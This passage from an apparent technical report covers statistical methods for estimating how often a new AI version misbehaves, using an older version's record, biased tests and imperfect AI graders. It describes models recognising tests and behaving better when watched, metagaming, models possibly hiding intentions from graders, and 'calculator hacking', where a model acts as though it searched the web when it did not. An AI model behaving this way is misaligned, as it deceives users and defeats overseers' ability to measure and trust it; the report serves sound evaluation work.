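The biotechnology trade group BIO objects that the draft ties borrowing too closely to situations where trials are hard to run, such as rare diseases, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists. BIO argues that relevant evidence should be used formally even when a full trial is possible. This objection is somewhat persuasive for AI too, because the record contains information about ordinary use that a short test lacks, yet developers could seldom claim that testing is impossible when they can usually collect more answers from B.

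Gu, Guo and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* that regulators ask for sensitivity analyses but do not specify which ones. They propose eight, two of which are easy to apply to version B. One repeats the analysis without the old data. B's result of 6 in 100 alone has a Wilson interval from 2.8% to 12.5%, so any confident answer about which side of a 5% limit B is on would come from A's data.

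The other is a tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong the old data would have to be to change the decision. With a prior worth 100 observations, B's estimate is 4%, and it would reach 5% if A's true rate were 4% instead of 2%. The developer can then ask whether the old grader could have missed half of the bad answers, which is a more concrete question than whether to trust the record.

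## When the measurement itself is biased

An evaluator of AI systems often has as much reason to doubt the new test as the old record.

### The bias term

Let b be the typical size of the test's bias, so that b² is its expected square. The expected squared error of B's measured rate is then v1 + b², and the best prior weight becomes

**w = (v1 + b²) / (v1 + b² + v0 + σ²)**

A larger test shrinks v1 but not b², so the prior weight never falls below b²/(b² + v0 + σ²), however many answers the developer collects. The table shows the weight that remains for the test of B, assuming that releases typically change the rate by 1 point.

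| Answers from B | No bias | Typical bias 1 point | Typical bias 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 46% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 50% | 20% |

At a rate of 2%, a test with a typical bias of 1 percentage point is worth at most p(1 − p)/b² = 196 unbiased answers, however many answers it includes. The first 196 answers provide half of that value. With a typical bias of 2 points, the limit is 49 unbiased answers.

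The over-strict grader gave a rate of 5.9% on 100,000 answers. If the typical change is 1 point and the typical bias is 2 points, the formula gives an estimate of 2.8%, which is much closer to the true rate of 2%.

The break-even rule changes in the same way. If the test is very large, A's rate is the better estimate whenever the true change between versions is smaller than the test's bias. Williams and colleagues attribute their results partly to their simulation's fixed bias, which matters most for behaviours whose rates barely changed.

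A developer can estimate b from its past forecasts, as it estimates σ from past releases. OpenAI reports that its simulated rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. On the log scale, the square of a bias that size is 0.16, about the same as the sampling variance of a rate based on six cases. A simulation with a typical bias of 1.5 would therefore never be more accurate than an unbiased test that found six cases, even if it replayed a million conversations. This figure is rough because the median includes some sampling error and doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors.

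The formula assumes that the bias is equally likely to be upward or downward and is unrelated to the change between versions. If the developer knows the direction and rough size of the bias, it should correct the measurement before weighting it.

### The test environment

By rerunning the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations, Williams and colleagues could measure how much of each error came from the test environment, meaning the software around the model. They write X → Y for model X answering prefixes taken from model Y's conversations. If r is the rate of a behaviour, the error of their forecast for GPT-5.4 is the product of two ratios:

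r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 in use) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 in use)]

The first bracket is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel. If old conversations make a behaviour look twice as common as it is and a faulty tool makes it look half as common, the forecast is correct. Repairing the tool would then raise the forecast to twice the true rate.

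The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because an unbiased simulation would have found about 35 cases in 100,000 answers and this one found the equivalent of two.

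The researchers attribute most of this error, and most of their other large errors, to the environment. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated answers with different software from what serves real users. They have since corrected this. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the 2.5 comes from one pair of releases about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if GPT-5.4 had been the first version with a browser, GPT-5.2's conversations would have contained few requests that called for one.

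Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services, and nobody can restore every file and service to its state at the time of the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of online services. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% with the full one,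 where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

A simulator can look realistic and still produce inaccurate rates, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving this one against this kind of judge. In a more relevant test, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, and OpenAI found misalignment rates "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But the simulator gets less help from the original session when a new model takes a different route through the task, so the environment may be least accurate for the models that have changed most.

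### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose B misbehaves in 6% of ordinary answers but recognises 60% of test prompts as tests, and misbehaves half as often on those. The test will then measure a rate of about 4.2%, and adding more prompts of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of it judged them in three ways. A detector classified each transcript as real use or a test. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for deception or other misconduct). Another checked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

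| Source of the transcripts | Detector classified as a test | Metagaming | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 29.06% | 0% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% | 0% |
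| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% | 0% |

The detector recognised 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests, mostly from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

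Detection shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. This is little evidence about behaviour, since a model that recognises a competition problem has no obvious reason to solve it differently. The metagaming figures are more worrying because the reasoning was unprompted and the rates are highest in the tests meant to measure misconduct. Monitors also judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployment.

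Even so, metagaming does not necessarily bias a result. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state that it is not harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, uses their published transcripts to question the label. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable.

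That trend matters when the developer compares versions. If A and B recognise tests equally often and respond in the same way, the bias lowers both rates and the comparison between them is still valid. If B recognises tests more often, it can look safer than A even if it isn't.

Averaging the test result with A's record may not help much here. Suppose the new training made B both more prone to misbehave and better at recognising tests. A's record then underestimates how often B misbehaves because B is worse than A, and the test underestimates it because B behaves better when tested. Any weighted average of the two will also be too low. A's record does have the advantage of coming from real conversations, very few of which resemble tests.

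### The make-up of the test set

The test's prompts are another source of bias. OpenAI draws its challenging prompts from cases that earlier models handled badly. These prompts provoked harassment in 21% of GPT-5.4's answers, more than 300 times the rate in use, which was about 0.06%. For sexual content, the test rate was about 60 times the rate in use. The test found no non-violent wrongdoing, although it occurred 11.4 times per 100,000 answers in use. Because the gap differs so much between categories, no single conversion factor would correct these rates.

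A few unsuitable prompts can also create an apparent change between versions. On the same kind of test, the share of hateful answers rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the score to requests to translate hateful text, a task the company's policies allow.

The best-known case of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The sampling error on these figures is tiny, and many readers took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

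Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes too large to give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime as well, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version usually checked for divisors, even when it listed the ones to check.

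A little algebra shows how much depended on the choice of numbers. If a model answers "prime" with probability g whatever the number, and a share q of the test numbers are prime, its accuracy is

q·g + (1 − q)(1 − g)

With q = 1, this equals g, so the test measured how often each version said yes. With q = ½, the accuracy is 50% for every value of g, and the two versions tie. About 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On a random sample of them, guessing at these rates would give the March version 13% and the June version 87%, so the same models would seem to have improved enormously. (Real models would do better than this on even numbers and other easy cases.)

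NIST explains in its work on cheating in evaluations that a score is invalid if the model reaches the right answer in a way the evaluator did not intend, whether or not it broke a rule. Always answering yes is a simple example.

Chen and colleagues had nevertheless found a real change in behaviour. The average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result. A company whose software relied on those reasoning steps could reasonably have complained. The study's mistake was to treat a change in the default guess as a loss of mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues revised it that August in response to the criticism. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether evaluation results in general reflect something intrinsic to the model or are artefacts of the prompt.

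Real conversations can also make a poor test set if they are old. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. This is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for an outside evaluator without access to private data.

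### Bias in the record

An earlier version's record can mislead even when it contains many cases. In the GPT-5 series, the median category varied more within a release than between adjacent releases. A prior mean taken over a whole release can therefore differ noticeably from the rate in its final weeks, which is usually the better starting point for the next version.

Williams and colleagues took their prefixes from the whole of each release for broader coverage, but later concluded that the most recent prefixes might have been better. A very short window is also risky, because it may fall in the school holidays or coincide with an unusual news story.

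Records can also contain plain mistakes. In their registered predictions, the researchers entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the typing error made the previous rate look off by a factor of 4.4 as a prediction, when it was off by a factor of 1.2. The researchers found and corrected the error during the analysis.

If a is the typical bias of the record, the developer should add a² to v0 + σ² in the formula for the prior weight. In the running example, if the typical change and the typical bias are both 1 point, A's 20,000 answers are worth about 98 answers from B, half as many as without the bias.

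### Calibrating the test with the old version

The developer knows A's rate in use, so it can run A through the new test and see how far the test is off. If the test exaggerates A's rate by some factor, it may exaggerate B's by the same factor, and the developer can divide it out:

**estimate for B = B's test rate × (A's rate in use / A's test rate)**

Suppose A, whose recorded rate is 2%, gives 4 bad answers in 100 on the new test. The test doubles A's rate, so B's 6% is corrected to 3%. This estimate uses 6 bad answers from B, 4 from A and 400 from A's record, so the sampling variance of its logarithm is 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/400 = 0.42, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 10.7%. With 10,000 new answers from each version and the same percentages, the interval would run from 2.6% to 3.5%. Calibration therefore replaces a fixed bias with sampling error, which more answers can reduce. Giving both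 versions the same prompts usually reduces that error further.

This calibration helps only if the test distorts both versions similarly. Suppose the two biases, measured in logarithms, each have mean zero and standard deviation b, and their correlation is ρ. Ignoring sampling error, the expected squared error is b² without calibration and 2b²(1 − ρ) with it, so full calibration helps only when ρ is greater than ½. At a lower positive correlation, the developer should apply only part of the correction by raising the ratio in brackets to the power ρ.

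The prime number test shows how badly calibration can fail. Suppose the developer knew that the March version's accuracy on a balanced set was 50%. Because that version scored 97.6% on the test, calibration would roughly halve the June version's score, from 2.4% to 1.2%. But the June version's accuracy on a balanced set was also about 50%, so the test had overstated the March version's accuracy and understated the June version's.

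Williams and colleagues publish figures that can be used to test calibration on real data. For nine categories, they list simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 next to the rates observed in actual use. The simulated GPT-5.4 rates come from prefixes of GPT-5.2 conversations. The paper doesn't label the prefixes behind the simulated GPT-5.2 rates, but they are very probably from the same conversations, as calibration requires, because the paper's charts include a run of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations and the rates differ from the earlier forecast based on GPT-5.1 conversations. The scaled forecasts below are this report's own calculations. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

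| Category | GPT-5.2 simulated | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 simulated | GPT-5.4 scaled | GPT-5.4 in use | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 37.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 | better |
| Hate | 14.3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 39.0 | better |
| Violence | 9.5 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 | better |
| Self-harm | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | better |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | none |
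| Sexual content involving minors | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 12.3 | slightly worse |
| Violent wrongdoing | 26.2 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.9 | worse |
| Sexual content | 100.3 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 110.2 | worse |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 | worse |

Scaling improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one unchanged, though the improvements were somewhat larger. Excluding extremism, the typical error fell from a factor of 1.40 to 1.29. When the same calculation for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is included, scaling worsened as many forecasts as it improved, 13 each, and left one unchanged.

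Sampling error explains much of this. If each rate came from about 200,000 answers, GPT-5.2's simulated and real rates differed by more than two standard errors only for harassment. For the other categories, the correction was small or could easily have been noise. Scaling the forecast by that correction added the noise of two more counts.

Harassment also has the most consistent history. The simulation underestimated it when replaying GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and scaling improved the forecast at all three changes of version. For violence, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, the direction of the error also stayed the same across all three versions. Scaling improved three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts for these four categories and lowered the fourth by about 1%, but it improved only one of the other five. Correcting only persistent errors looks promising, but such a rule is easy to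 find after seeing the results, so a developer should test it on later releases before relying on it.

This trial omits the categories with the largest errors because the published table covers only disallowed content. GPT-5.2's actual rate of calculator hacking was 11.0 per 100,000 answers. If replaying GPT-5.2 in the simulation had produced almost none, the developer would have known before the release that it could not rely on its forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4.

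OpenAI has since used the old version in this way, at least as a check. For GPT-5.5, it compared GPT-5.4's real rates with simulated ones from the same conversations and, because they differed, acknowledged "significant biases" in its estimates. It suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, and that these may affect the two models differently, in which case scaling would not remove them. For coding agents, OpenAI ran both models on the same prefixes and mainly reported how they compared. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, almost always at low severity. Such a comparison can be valid even if the absolute rates are wrong, as long as the test treats both versions alike.

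## Unlabelled cases and imperfect graders

B's test answers need labels before anyone can count the bad ones. In large collections, most labels come from an AI grader that makes mistakes, and many cases have no label. A's record can help fill these gaps, but it can also distort the measurement of B.

### Labelling one case

Suppose a developer has a set of old, unlabelled transcripts, some from real users and some from automated tests. The developer runs the detector from the study of evaluation awareness described above, which flagged about 99% of test transcripts and 5.38% of real ones. If the detector flags one of the old transcripts, how likely is that transcript to be a test?

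Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

**odds after the flag = odds before the flag × P(flag | test) / P(flag | real)**

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.99/0.0538 = 18.4. If 1% of the transcripts are tests, the odds that a given transcript is a test are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18.4 to 99 after it, a probability of about 16%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 10,000 transcripts, the detector flags 99 of the 100 tests and 533 of the 9,900 real conversations, so only 99 of its 632 flags are correct.

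Psychologists met this problem long before there were language models. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone, meaning the frequency of the condition among the people tested. For the transcripts, a flag makes "test" the likelier label only if

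P(test) × 0.99 > P(real) × 0.0538

which requires tests to be more than about 5.2% of the pile. Below that, the developer makes fewer mistakes by ignoring the detector and labelling everything "real".

| Share of tests in the pile | Chance that a flagged transcript is a test | Mistakes per 10,000 if the developer follows the detector | Mistakes if it labels everything "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 538 | 10 |
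| 1% | 16% | 534 | 100 |
| 5% | 49% | 516 | 500 |
| 10% | 67% | 494 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 95% | 319 | 5,000 |

At the other extreme, if tests exceed 98.9% of the pile, even an unflagged transcript is more likely to be a test.

The rule treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the flag marked possible help with a violent crime, a 16% chance of a real case would easily justify having a person read the transcript. At that probability, reading is worthwhile whenever missing a real case is more than 5.4 times as bad as checking a false alarm.

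A second flag from another detector would raise the probability from 16% to 77% if the two detectors had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently. But two AI detectors may well react to the same exam-style format, and then the second flag would add very little.

Some graders report a probability instead of a flag, and that probability already includes a base rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the correction, which is to multiply the reported odds by the new prior odds and divide by the old ones. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of tests and real conversations gives a transcript a 90% chance of being a test, then in a set of transcripts where 1% are tests, the corrected chance is 8%.

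This works only if the reported probabilities were accurate under the old base rate. Dixon (2026) points out in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* that a language model that writes "70% likely" has only produced text. The number can change with the wording of the prompt, so the evaluator has to check such numbers against reference cases before treating them as probabilities.

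### Base-rate neglect and the wrong base rate

Someone who knows that the detector catches 99% of tests may wrongly conclude that a flagged transcript is 99% likely to be a test. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues make this mistake with diagnoses, confusing the chance that a patient with a condition shows a sign with the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition.

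Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In a problem from Kahneman and Tversky, 85% of the cabs in a city are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab in a night-time accident was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is 41%, but many people answer 80%.

One objection, another case of the reference class problem, is that 15% may be the wrong base rate. If most cabs working at night near the scene are blue, the city-wide figure is misleading and 80% could be too low. People can also rely too heavily on a base rate. The same paper on personality judgments notes that even irrelevant base rates influenced people's answers when experimenters supplied them.

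The objection applies to the transcripts too. If the flagged transcript came from the account of a company that tests AI systems, and 40% of the transcripts from such accounts are tests, the probability that it is a test rises from 16% to 92%. The detector's error rates were also measured on a particular class of transcripts. Many of the real conversations it wrongly flagged involved schoolwork, so it might flag 20% of real conversations from a tutoring service. If 1% of that service's transcripts were tests, a flagged transcript would have only a 5% probability of being one.

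The developer can settle much of this by labelling a random sample of the transcripts by hand. If 2 of 200 are tests, the Wilson interval for the share of tests runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The whole interval is below 5.2%, so when the developer knows nothing else about a transcript, a flag should not change its label.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

When the aim is to estimate B's rate, the developer doesn't need to know which individual flags are wrong. It needs only the grader's error rates. Let S be the sensitivity (the share of bad answers that the grader flags) and F the false-positive rate (the share of clean answers that it flags). If B's true rate is θ, the grader flags a share

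p = S·θ + F·(1 − θ)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives

**θ = (p − F) / (S − F)**

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI graders. If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 6% of B's answers, B's true rate is about 0.05/0.89 = 5.6%. For the over-strict grader in the earlier example, which caught everything but flagged 4% of clean answers, the correction brings 6% back down to about 2%.

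The raw 6% was nearly right because the two kinds of error partly cancelled. With these error rates, they cancel completely when the true rate is 9.1%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that, and too low when it is above. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge that made 24 mistakes (8 false positives and 16 misses) but moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. Such a judge can be good enough for estimating a rate even if it is too unreliable to trust on a single answer.

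S and F come from answers that both people and the grader have labelled, so they have sampling error of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²·S(1 − S)/m₁ ] / (S − F)²

Here n is the number of machine-graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and bad answers in the hand-labelled set. Suppose people labelled 200 answers as clean and 40 as bad, and the grader flagged 2 of the clean answers and 36 of the bad ones. With 100 machine-graded answers from B, the standard error is 2.8 points. With unlimited machine-graded answers, it would still be 0.8 points, and only more hand labels could reduce it.

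Most of the remaining error comes from F, because nearly all answers are clean when a behaviour is rare. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the hand-labelling between clean and bad answers, which for this grader works out to about five clean answers for every bad one. A developer with few bad answers can therefore still do the most useful part of the work, which is labelling clean ones.

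The correction becomes unreliable when F is close to p. In the study of AI recommenders, the judge's accuracy on one class of items in a film catalogue was estimated from three hand labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews that people had labelled as similar or not. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. Even with this many labels, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 9.0%. If such a grader flagged 6% of B's answers, the corrected rate would be 5.7% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end. The paper sets negative corrected rates to zero.

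A grader can also miss so many defects that its flagged rate is zero, leaving nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge of customer-transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Elsewhere the judge found about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified. Correcting for this would multiply a flagged rate by five, but the paper treats such figures as rough, partly because the fifth refers to kinds of defect, while the correction needs the share of defective turns that the judge caught.

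### When the grader's errors change with the version

Developers often measure S and F on an earlier version because its answers already have hand labels. But B may write in a different style. If that doubles the grader's false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the same 6% flag rate implies a true rate of 0.04/0.88 = 4.5% instead of 5.6%. With a release limit of 5%, the two figures lead to opposite decisions.

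The error rates measured on A are therefore a prior for the grader's error rates on B, and the developer can weight them like any other prior. Suppose new versions typically change the false-positive rate by 1 point. If the rate on A's answers is 1%, the earlier formula gives k = 98. The developer then learns about as much about F from A's labelled answers, however many there are, as from 98 clean, hand-labelled answers from B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the developer would need about 2,300 clean, hand-labelled answers from each version.

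Sensitivity can also change. If it fell by half, to 45%, the 6% flag rate would imply a true rate of 11.4%. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier releases, and they warn that detecting deception often depends on the model stating its intentions in its reasoning. Future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the grader in their WildChat test, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but a grader that cannot see the reasoning would probably miss more.

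Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. If the grader's false-positive rate on B is F′ but the developer uses F, the corrected rate is off by

(1 − θ)(F′ − F) / (S − F)

For a good grader, S − F is close to 1 and the error is about as large as the change in the false-positive rate, but with a poor grader the error can be many times larger than that change.

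Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. S − F was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics, the models were almost tied and the judge's quality looked similar for both, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

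Fiedler recommends reporting S, F and S − F for each model, with intervals, and checking whether S − F differs between models. The mathematics result shows that passing this check isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for different models. When a developer cannot label enough of B's answers, it can at least use plausible ranges for S and F to bound the true rate. If S is between 80% and 95% and F is between 0.5% and 2%, a flag rate of 6% implies a true rate between 4.3% and 6.9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach further with a statistical model that constrains how bad a judge can be.

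### Label shift

Sometimes the developer has many unlabelled answers from the new version but no hand labels. It can still estimate the new rate of bad answers if only the proportion has changed, and bad and clean answers each look as they did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift. Their example is a classifier that detects pneumonia from X-rays. Its developers trained it when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5%. If X-rays of pneumonia still look the same, the developers can work out the new rate from the predictions and the classifier's known errors. The estimator works for any number of classes, and for two it amounts to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

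Saerens and colleagues use a different calculation that starts from the old rate. It alternates between two steps.

1. Give each unlabelled case a probability of being bad, using Bayes' rule with the current estimate of the rate.
2. Average those probabilities to get a new estimate, and return to step 1.

The grader with S = 90% and F = 1% flags 6 of 100 answers from B. If we start from A's rate of 2%, Bayes' rule gives a flagged answer a 65% chance of being bad and an unflagged one a 0.2% chance, which average 4.1% over all 100 answers. Repeating the calculation from 4.1% gives 5.2%, then 5.5%, and the estimate settles at 5.6%, the same as the Rogan-Gladen figure.

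When the classifier reports probabilities, this procedure can do better than counting flags. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. Their method estimated 14.7%, and the method based on counts of predicted classes estimated 18.1%. Both were too high, which is a bad sign for estimating a rate of 2% this way. At a true rate of 20%, the estimates were closer, at 21.4% and 24.2%.

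They also provide a test of whether the rate has changed. The test divides the probability of the new data at the new estimate by their probability at the old rate. With two classes, the change is significant at the 5% level if twice the logarithm of this ratio exceeds 3.84. For B's six flags in 100 answers, the value is 2.9, which would not establish that B differs from A.

All of this depends on each class looking the same in the new data as in the old. That is a natural assumption in medicine, because a disease tends to cause the same symptoms whether it is rare or common. It is plausible for one version of an AI system over a few weeks, if the only change is that users ask for something harmful more often. It is much less plausible between versions, because new training can change both how often B misbehaves and how its answers read. Lipton and colleagues also require that every class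 in the new data appeared in the old, which fails if B misbehaves in a new way.

The developer cannot detect such a failure from flags alone, because extra false positives look the same as a rise in B's true rate. The developer needs hand labels from B to tell them apart.

### A small hand-labelled sample

If people can label some of B's answers, the developer no longer has to assume that the grader's errors are unchanged. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, under the name prediction-powered inference. It takes the machine's rate on a large set and adds the average difference between human and machine labels on a small random sample:

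**estimate = machine rate on the large set + (hand rate − machine rate) on the small sample**

Suppose the grader flags 6% of 10,000 answers from B, and people label another 500. They find 20 bad answers (4.0%), while the grader flags 27 of the same 500 (5.4%). The grader's rate is 1.4 points too high, so the estimate for B is 6.0 − 1.4 = 4.6%. This is higher than the 4.0% from the hand labels alone because the grader flagged a smaller share of those 500 answers than of the 10,000. The estimate's standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the hand labels alone.

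A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the information from the grader by a weight λ chosen to reduce the variance:

estimate = hand rate + λ × (machine rate on the large set − machine rate on the small sample)

In the example, λ is about 0.66, the estimate is 4.4% and the standard error falls to 0.6 points. If the grader is useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate is the hand-labelled rate, so a bad grader does little harm. The Rogan-Gladen correction lacks this protection because it divides by S − F, which is near zero for a useless grader. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate hand labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. On mathematics, its estimate was within about 1 point of the true difference.

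These methods treat the hand labels as correct. In the study of AI recommenders, the labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which could pull people towards it, according to the paper. If reviewers accept the grader's mistakes, the measured difference between their labels and the grader's shrinks, and so does the correction. Reviewers should therefore label each answer before they see the grader's verdict.

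A machine grader may not be needed at all. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that, for a fixed number of hand labels, none would have given a more precise corrected rate than the human labels alone. Judges often disagree with people on such questions. On a clearer task, with the 90% and 1% error rates used here, the corrected rate would have about a third of the variance of the human-only rate, given enough machine-graded answers.

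A developer might reuse A's hand labels to save money. Lee and colleagues describe what each method assumes in that case. The table applies their comparison to the running example, where A's true rate is 2%, S = 90% and F = 1% on A's answers, and 6% of B's answers are flagged.

| What the developer carries over from A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it uses the raw flags | 6.0% |
| The rate of bad answers | 2.0% |
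| The average difference between hand and machine rates, as in prediction-powered inference | 5.2% |
| The chance that a flagged or unflagged answer is bad | 4.1% |
| The grader's error rates S and F, as in the Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.6% |

If the grader makes the same errors on both versions, 5.6% is correct. The estimates of 5.2% and 4.1% are too low because they rely on quantities that depend on A's rate as well as on the grader. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore the better choice with old labels, while PPI++ is usually better with fresh labels from B. If B's style has doubled the grader's false-positive rate, the true rate is 4.5% and every figure in the table is wrong.

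### Counting the prior twice

Suppose people have labelled a random 100 of B's answers and found 6 bad ones, and another 1,000 answers have no labels. To complete the data set, an analyst assumes that 2% of the unlabelled answers are bad, which was the rate for A. This adds 20 bad answers, for a total of 26 in 1,100, or 2.4%, and the analyst reports that B has barely changed from A.

The conclusion is circular. The 1,000 filled-in labels contain no information about B, because the analyst would have assigned the same 20 bad answers whatever B had done. If the developer then combines the completed data with a prior worth 100 observations, the estimate is 2.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The correct calculation uses only the 100 real labels and gives 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. In general, filling in u unlabelled cases at the prior mean m gives

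(k·m + u·m + s) / (k + u + n)

which is the usual update with a prior worth k + u observations instead of k. Here the developer meant to use a prior worth 100 observations and used one worth 1,100. The more cases nobody has labelled, the stronger the evidence for "no change" appears to be.

If the labelled cases are a random sample, the developer can leave out the unlabelled ones without biasing the estimated failure rate. If people labelled only the answers that users complained about, the unlabelled answers may have a different failure rate, and without more labels the developer can only put bounds on it.

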